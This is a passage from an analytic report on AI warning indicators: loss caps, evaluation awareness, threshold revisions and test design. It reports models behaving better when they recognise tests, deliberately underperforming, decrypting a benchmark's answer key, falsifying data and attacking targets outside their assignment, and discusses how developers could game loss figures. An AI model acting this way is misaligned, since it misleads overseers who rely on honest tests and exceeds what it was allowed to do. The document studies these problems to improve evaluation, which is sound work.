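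Ord's other objection was that OpenAI had measured loss on computer code. Newer models train more heavily on code, so their loss could fall faster on code than on other text. Two months earlier, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, had used benchmarks to compare models trained on different data, because they considered loss on one fixed dataset unsuitable for that. In their small-scale experiments, better data contributed about three times as much to pretraining efficiency between 2019 and 2025 as better model design did. If the same is true at large companies, the problem affects most of the progress that the curve is supposed to measure.

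Some evidence counts against Ord's objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) measured the loss of 19 freely downloadable models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the three sets of results correlated strongly. But these weren't OpenAI's models, and one company's loss could still fall unusually fast on code despite a strong correlation across the 19 models.

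A second company's data provide a better check. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his warning that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026, but its figures suggest a milder change than OpenAI's:

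| Anthropic models | Fall in loss | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.313 to 0.250 | 0.020 |
| Mythos Preview to the best internal model (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

Anthropic's rate roughly doubled, even with an unreleased model included, whereas METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of its fit. These averages would not show a sudden drop just before April, but they are more consistent with gw's explanation than with a sevenfold acceleration across the industry.

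### Equal loss, different ability

Kaplan published the curve in a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can help forecast how strong a model will be. He first objects to using it as a limit because it misses everything a model learns in the second stage of training. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and 机器之心 gives the figures.

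| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) also points this out.

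OpenAI's text-prediction loss barely moved during the acceleration of 2024, which is a serious weakness in a warning signal. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Anyone watching loss alone would have missed the acceleration, and publicity can't explain the failure because the figures were still private.

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. Among the 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the overall rate for the best freely downloadable models, which improved by 13.3 points a year, and it suggests that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A fixed cap would therefore permit a more capable model every year even if everyone obeyed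 it honestly. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies, especially if a cap made them put more effort into other methods.

Loss may still be a better guide than the measure some laws already use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify the most advanced models partly by whether their training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, fell below that threshold. According to Kaplan, this is because better algorithms now contribute so much that total computing power is a weaker indicator of a model's ability than its loss.

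### A limit rewards looking weaker

A developer that wants to look good can't easily fake a low loss on text its model hasn't trained on, because the model has to predict that text. Faking a high loss is much easier. Similarly, a student can't easily score above their knowledge in a well-guarded exam but can easily leave questions blank.

When loss was a private research tool, a developer that distorted it would have misled only itself. Publishing it gives companies some reason to want a low figure, which impresses investors and customers. A binding limit would instead give them a reason to want a high one, because the company with the higher loss could keep training. Distorted loss figures would then tend to hide capability jumps, whereas inflated benchmark scores tend to cause false alarms.

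Kaplan's second objection is that a company would lose almost nothing by looking weaker on this measure, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Some ordinary training methods can raise the loss without weakening the finished model, so a company might come to use them without intending to cheat. By contrast, a company could only get a worse score on a broad capability test by selling a worse product or misreporting its results. This argument is strongest for models on sale, if evaluators test the version that customers use, and weaker for models that a company keeps for its own research.

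The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar criticism in a comment on Manheim's post. He thought developers could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities they cared about. Manheim replied that the loss of a pretrained model was harder to game than most other plausible measures, although he agreed that a company could easily sabotage its results on a given dataset.

Manheim and Stein-Perlman can both be right, because they are judging different threats. Manheim's point is persuasive if developers are mostly trying to build good models and the limit tempts them only slightly. Stein-Perlman's is the safer assumption if complying would set a company back by months. The carmakers' record suggests that high stakes, a known test and weak checks make the second situation fairly likely.

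They agreed that a limit covering only pretraining would be inadequate. Stein-Perlman preferred caps on computing power, because companies under a loss limit could keep discovering better methods and then use them all at once when the limit ended. Manheim thought the right first step was to stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share many of these worries but still favour a limit. They give the deliberately silly example of a model that can never write the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this at once. To catch subtler cases, auditors would need to be able to read the training code and data, and to train the model briefly to bring out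 any hidden ability. Even then, it might be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company can have good reasons to change its training objective. They still consider loss harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe, because loss is at least a concrete number.

### Whether a limit would shift the danger

Kaplan's third objection is that companies that obeyed a cap on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards. Heavy training in a faulty environment can teach a model to pursue high scores, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

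Kaplan also compared four Claude models that entered later training at about the same time. In an automated audit, their scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and none of them combined a weaker pretrained model with much heavier reinforcement learning, which is the combination he fears.

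OpenAI has the opposite worry. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and track finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What later data could reveal

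Neither company has adopted a loss limit, so the figures published so far can't show its effects. If developers do adopt one, the most useful measure will be how fast ability rises among models with the same loss. Ivanov's estimate gives a rough baseline of 7 points a year on the Epoch index. If the gain rose to 15 points a year under a limit, loss would have become a worse guide to ability. That alone wouldn't show that anyone had gamed it, because a shift towards reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

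The extra training that Larsen and colleagues suggest for auditors could help to separate the two.

| Finding under a limit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ability at a given loss rises at about the old rate | Little or no publication effect |
| It rises faster, and brief extra training barely lowers the loss | Developers have moved their effort to later training |
| It rises faster, and brief extra training lowers the loss sharply | The official figure hid some of the model's ability |
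| Loss is unusually high on the official text but not on other text | Developers have adjusted to the official test |

The second row would still be a publication effect, even though every reported figure was accurate. In the last row, a mismatch would be suspicious because Ivanov found that loss on different kinds of text usually moves together.

Timing would also help detect this distortion. Publication alone gives developers no reason to raise their loss, so the distortion should appear only after a limit takes effect, and mainly at companies that have accepted it. Developers outside the agreement could serve as a comparison group.

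Other patterns would be less informative. Models might cluster just above the limit, but honest companies would stop there too. Loss might fall more slowly in 2027 simply because OpenAI had finished catching up or Anthropic had postponed training its next model.

OpenAI's 13 figures cover about four years, or roughly three models a year, so it would take years to detect anything but a large change from one company's record. Companies would also have to keep publishing the loss of every model, including unreleased ones. If they reported only the models that met the limit, the record would look reassuring even if other models had not met it.

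## Models that can recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in the laboratory because engineers had written software to recognise the test. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data often includes benchmark questions and papers on evaluators' methods. Economic indicators have no close parallel. Companies may change their plans after reading about the yield curve, but they don't behave differently while someone is recording bond yields.

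Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It distorts a warning signal only if the model also acts differently in tests. Researchers have measured recognition much more thoroughly than its effects on behaviour.

### How well models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and ask which are which. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best of nine models reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. An area of 0.83 means that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time.

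Li and colleagues tried 12 newer models on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The areas ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 isn't a clean measure of progress, because the two studies used different transcripts and questions. The wording of the questions alone could lower a model's result by up to 0.08. Writing style also mattered, as every model they compared rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, whoever the user was.

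Asking models directly whether they are being tested gives a high estimate of their awareness, because a model that can recognise a test when prompted may never consider the question while working. Researchers therefore also count how often models mention a test in the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes counts by OpenAI and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Anthropic also looks for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5.2.

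| Model | Setting | Evidence | Share showing awareness | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | Written reasoning | 41% | 28% (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Written reasoning | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | Internal activity | 43% | 36% (Opus 5.5) |

The rows aren't comparable. Astra's rate in Apollo's tests rose to 51% when the model reasoned at maximum length, which gives it more chances to mention a test. Anthropic counts a transcript only if the internal signs link awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model makes. Models rarely mention testing on other kinds of task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of how models respond to hints about a user's preferences, found rates below 5% in every condition for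 11 of 15 models.

The ability to recognise a test seems to spread quickly between developers. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six freely downloadable models and found an internal signal in each that separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats (area under the curve above 0.7). At least 94% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the signal predicted poorly which responses would show it. The signal may partly reflect format, because benchmark questions look different from ordinary chats. In the two models whose training the researchers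 could follow, the signal was already present after pretraining and became clearer in the next stage of training.

### A model that identified its benchmark

A model can recognise that it is being tested without knowing which test it is taking. In March 2026 Anthropic described a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 also identified the test, BrowseComp, a public set of 1,266 questions that require difficult web searches. The Decoder reports that on two of the questions the model began with an ordinary search, came to suspect that it was taking a test, worked out which one and found the answer key online. The benchmark's creators had encrypted the answers, but the means of decrypting them was also public.

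This is a direct cost of publishing test material. It isn't contamination, because the model found the answers during the test.

The effect on the score was tiny, although the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in its record of AI incidents, warns that such behaviour undermines the integrity of evaluations. When Anthropic checked its best BrowseComp result, it flagged only 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again, and the model still got eight of them right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could make this correction because it had the transcripts, which someone who saw only the published score would not have had.

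Keeping the test secret would have prevented this case, but it wouldn't stop models from recognising other tests. When the UK AI Security Institute wrote a new cybersecurity test for GPT-6 Astra, the model still frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. It couldn't have read about that test, though it may have read about similar ones. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, argues that developers should remove details of specific tests from training data for this reason, but acknowledges that the support for this is so far mostly intuition and conceptual arguments.

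### When a test measures behaviour

Some tests check what a model chooses to do, such as whether it respects a restriction or reports its work honestly. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then

measured rate of misbehaviour = *a* × rate when aware + (1 − *a*) × rate when unaware,

where *a* is the share of test runs in which the model is aware. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when unaware and 2% when aware. If it recognises 28% of the tests, as GPT-5.5 did in Apollo's count, the measured rate is 7.8%. If its successor recognises 41%, the rate falls to 6.7%. The new model would look safer even if it behaved exactly like the old one in real use.

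Experiments suggest that models can behave better when they recognise a test, but the size of the effect varies a great deal. When Anthropic suppressed one of Opus 4.6's internal signals of awareness, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in Igor Ivanov's shortform thread. This put it above the ordinary rate for the earlier Opus 4.5. Suppressing other signals of awareness had much less effect. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, but that awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

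The largest measured change comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). peralice gave models a task with an obvious improper shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative, but it gives some support to Kaplan's worry that Fable 5.2 did well in Anthropic's audit partly because it recognised that it was being audited.

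OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.

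A model can therefore recognise a test and still misjudge which behaviour will score well. In OpenAI's example, a model correctly identifies a safety test but concludes that it should follow every instruction, when the test is meant to check whether it refuses dangerous ones. Peralice's line may have had such a large effect on Fable 5.2 because it mentioned agents' behaviour, which hinted at the test's purpose. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't be sure.

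A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. In the UK institute's test, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. If Astra did this only when it correctly concluded that the targets were simulated, the test would exaggerate the danger. But the institute notes that other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions, so a model that believes it is in a test can still do harm.

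Researchers can check whether test awareness explains an apparent improvement by leaving out the cases where a model mentions a test. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra took 34 seriously misaligned actions, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra took 57% fewer. Awareness that Astra wrote down therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unwritten awareness still could, and Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that it could be common.

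Because of this uncertainty, evaluators have already withheld or discounted some results. In 2025 Anthropic did not report full results from a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had so often identified them as tests (explanation quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model for the same reason. Apollo reported that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way, given the model's awareness of being tested and the three days available for testing.

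There is good evidence that awareness of being tested can change the results of behaviour tests, but no reliable way to correct a score for it. cheema criticises Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for including how often awareness influenced a choice but hardly any estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

### When a test measures ability

The signals meant to warn of capability jumps mostly measure ability, so the dangerous error would be a score that is too low. There is much less evidence that recognising a test lowers ability scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Ability scores may also be less sensitive to recognition than behaviour scores, because Hsu and Arnesen's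 results suggest that its effect depends on what a model thinks the test is for, and the purpose of a programming problem or a search question is usually plain. Training has also rewarded models for solving such problems. If so, recognition will often leave ability scores unchanged. Where it has clearly affected one, as with BrowseComp, it raised the score.

The exceptions matter because a single missed alarm could do serious harm. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed in Apollo Research's tests. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 and concluded that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming in METR's own tests of ability, partly because an AI review of the model's written reasoning found no sign of it. That check is less reassuring for newer models, since OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about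 misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

Even a small chance of deliberate underperformance would matter if it affected many tests at once. In Bova and colleagues' model, the weaker set of tests, with equal effort at every level, missed a dangerous ability about 8% of the time. If a model underperformed on a random fifth of those tests, the figure would rise to about 14%, and evaluators could bring it back down by running more tests. But if there were a 20% chance that the model underperformed on all of them, the chance of a miss would be

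0.2 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.26,

and no number of additional tests of the same kind could reduce it below 20%. Nobody has measured the real probability, so the calculation shows only why evaluators can't treat a long list of low scores as independent pieces of evidence.

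## What acting on AI warnings does to their record

If a developer responds to an AI warning by adding safeguards and no disaster follows, the warning can look false, like a warning of a banking crisis that people averted. How much this distorts the record depends on what the warning predicted and how strongly people responded.

### Predicting an ability or predicting harm

A warning can predict that a model will gain an ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers, or that the ability will cause harm. Safeguards can prevent the harm without removing the ability, so evaluators can still test the model to see whether a prediction about its ability was right. If a predicted harm doesn't occur, either the safeguards worked or there was never much danger.

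Suppose evaluators raise ten alarms, and models gain the predicted ability after eight of them. Four of those eight abilities would lead to serious harm if nobody responded, but safeguards prevent the harm in three of the four cases.

| What counts as a correct alarm | Nobody responds | Developers add safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The ability appeared | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Serious harm followed | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

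The safeguards cut the alarms' precision from 40% to 10% when the alarms are scored on harm, but leave it at 80% when they are scored on ability.

OpenAI's warning about its Astra model could be checked in this way. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold.

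The warning was therefore correct, whether or not anyone ever uses Astra in an attack. But OpenAI made both judgments itself, and it was already testing Astra when it gave the warning. OpenAI took the 25 days between the two announcements to confirm a test result, so they don't count as lead time before a new ability appeared.

A warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, will be harder to score. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

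If no such attack has happened by September 2027, the agents may have lacked the ability, developers may have trained them to behave better, or security measures may have contained them. Researchers could test the agents' ability on a simulated network, but there is no comparable test for an attack that didn't happen. Amodei was also trying to persuade companies to slow down and use the time to make their models safer. If he succeeds, the harm he warned of becomes less likely.

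Predictions about ability aren't completely free of this problem either. A company that stops training a model delays the ability as well as the harm, so the length of past pauses matters.

### How large the responses have been

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training in the second half of 2026.

| Period | What the company said prompted it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | The Hugging Face breach and early test results for Astra | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold |
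| September–October | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models |
| November | A decision to require better security and alignment | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes its August measures to the breach and the Astra results. Only the Astra results were a warning based on a test of ability. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the breach caught OpenAI's officials unaware.

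The August pause was partial. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, from Hürriyet Daily News, reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. The company also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

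KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the next pause as the second in three months. The pause had ended by 24 October, when Reuters published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's delay is the only one of the three that didn't follow an incident. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had announced earlier that month that it had met its warning threshold for faster AI research. Meeting the threshold may have influenced the decision, but we can't tell how much from the reason Amodei gave.

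Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

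The two assessments are compatible. A six-week delay could erase much of a company's lead over a rival. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the postponed model can start training with better methods, which makes up for much of the lost time.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposed requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days by law. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they don't independently confirm Lifland's results.

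### Whether such responses could distort a record

A delay turns a correct forecast into a miss only if it pushes the event past the forecast's deadline. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that an ability will appear within a year, with every day of that year equally likely. A three-day delay then makes the forecast wrong only if the ability would have appeared in the last three days, a chance of less than 1%. The table does the same calculation for Lifland's median estimates, which are very uncertain and assume that the waiting periods apply to every improved model.

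| Response | Event delayed | Estimated delay | Chance of spoiling a correct one-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Under 1% |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | 4% |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 8% |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | 17% |
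| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 29–42% |

The November delay would also have a tiny effect on METR's time horizon. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a three-day delay lowers the reading on any given date by about 2%, which is too little to detect when the margin of error for a single model can be several hours either way.

Several critics think companies should slow down far more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A slowdown that long would make most of today's forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities wrong, though everyone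 would know that the slowdown was the cause.

Action is more likely to falsify forecasts of harm, because a company can fix a particular security flaw in two weeks even if the fix does nothing to slow progress. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. The company tightened its research environments in August, but a configuration error still gave a research model limited internet access in September. The new measures may have prevented other incidents that outsiders don't know about.

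A pause doesn't prove that a company was responding to danger, either. Liu Xiaojie, who reported Altman's comments for the Chinese outlet Yicai, also mentioned readers who suspected that a company could cite safety to explain a disappointing training run. Outsiders would find it hard to tell that excuse from a real safety concern. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Verified reasons for each pause would also make it easier to score the warnings that came before it.

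### Whether warnings can speed up progress

A published sign of rapid progress could have the opposite effect by attracting investment or prompting competitors to hurry. A warning that AI was about to improve faster would then be partly self-fulfilling.

Companies have reasons not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how all the companies might be better off slowing down together, but each gains by continuing while the others wait. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But this pressure would exist without any public indicator, so it doesn't show that publishing one speeds up the race.

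The evidence on investment is anecdotal. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period. Investors may have liked the hint that its models were powerful, the prospect of rules that would also bind its rivals, or something else. We can't tell which from one morning's share price, and a higher price doesn't necessarily mean more spending on AI.

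财联社, a Chinese financial news service, called OpenAI's August announcement the latest fashion in showing off what a model can do. OpenAI had a motive to impress investors, some of whom were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. But it had also just suffered a serious breach, which was reason enough to pause.

A better test would compare what rival companies spent after surprisingly high published scores with what they spent after similar advances that no indicator had recorded. Real progress attracts money even when no indicator records it, through better products and growing sales, so only the extra spending after published scores would be an effect of publication.

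Even a very small effect could cancel out the response to a warning. If publicity made AI progress 1% faster for a year, abilities would arrive almost four days early, more than the estimated two or three days gained by Anthropic's delay. A 1% effect would be nearly impossible to detect in the available data.

### False alarms and trust

People can also stop heeding warnings after several false alarms. Tornado warnings provide much better evidence on this than AI does, since forecasters issue thousands of them and most are false.

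*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. The study measured casualties, not behaviour, so it doesn't show whether residents ignored the warnings.

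Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked residents how they had responded to tornado warnings. People were less likely to take protective action in counties where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. But that share didn't predict how many false alarms people thought there had been, so it is less clear that distrust was the cause.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm record nor its number of warnings predicted whether people would take shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

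An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice, and varied how often the advice they received was a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both decisions and compliance. However, the participants weren't in danger, and people may behave differently in a real storm.

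Together these studies suggest that a few false alarms are unlikely to destroy trust, although a very poor record probably does some damage. Trust in AI warnings may be more fragile. Unlike the weather service, an AI company that announces a dangerous ability is also advertising a powerful product, so people may distrust its warning before any alarm has proved false.

A warning's record can appear to improve when people stop trusting it. In the ten-alarm example, if developers stopped adding safeguards, serious harm would follow four alarms instead of one, and the warnings would look four times as precise.

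### Thresholds that companies have rewritten

A company can also change a warning's record by redefining the event it was meant to predict. If the company raises a capability threshold after an alarm, a model that would have confirmed the warning under the old threshold may fall short of the new one.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a threshold in its policy with a checkpoint. The threshold had required stronger safeguards for models that showed an early ability to operate and copy themselves autonomously. Reaching the checkpoint required more testing and faster preparation but didn't automatically trigger the safeguards. Anthropic described the new policy as more flexible and nuanced. A week later, it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The release doesn't show that the model would have crossed the old threshold, though the timing gives some reason for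 suspicion.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its safety framework sets thresholds for, and said it would handle that risk through other policies. It also said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, but promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly.

Other revisions have kept the threshold the same but weakened what a company must do after crossing it, which doesn't make an earlier alarm false. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its security had to be able to stop. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

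OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks is a counterexample. OpenAI hardly changed the definition between the first version of its framework in December 2023 and the 2025 revision, and it still announced that Astra had met the threshold. Crossing it led to stronger safeguards rather than a permanent ban on release, so the company had less to gain from changing the definition.

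## Designs that keep an indicator informative

Evaluators can discourage companies from gaming a test by making its results harder to manipulate, increasing the chance of detection, or raising the penalty. Other remedies deal with luck, saturation, and records that nobody can interpret later.

### Hidden and regularly replaced questions

Held-out tests protect against contamination because evaluators keep the questions away from developers and out of training data. Sarma and colleagues also recommend adding new questions every month and having a program generate some while the test is running. Replacing questions regularly delays saturation too, which leading benchmarks often reach within two years of release.

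Hidden test questions can still leak, because evaluators often have to send them to a model running on the developer's computers. Freshly generated questions can't leak in advance, but a model can learn the pattern used to generate them. Neither method stops a developer from training on similar tasks.

Keeping test tasks secret has probably helped only modestly so far, since leaving out METR's public tasks barely changed most models' time horizons. Secrecy could help more if scores had legal consequences. New tasks are expensive to produce. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost at least $160,000.

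Replacing a test also makes it harder to compare old and new results. When METR revised its task set, for example, the estimated doubling time became shorter. Suppose last year's best model has a horizon of four hours on the old tasks and six on the new ones, and this year's best has 12 hours on the new ones. Horizons doubled on the same tasks, but comparing 12 with four would suggest that they tripled. Evaluators should therefore run both versions on several models before they retire the old one. The overlap doesn't have to be complete, because according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of its benchmarks. But developers have to keep old models available, and evaluators should keep the scores they originally published rather than rely only on a recalculated history like that of the Leading Economic Index.

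### Evaluators inside the company

Hidden questions don't help if a company keeps its best model to itself or publishes only favourable results. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argued that evaluators need expertise and independence, meaning they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

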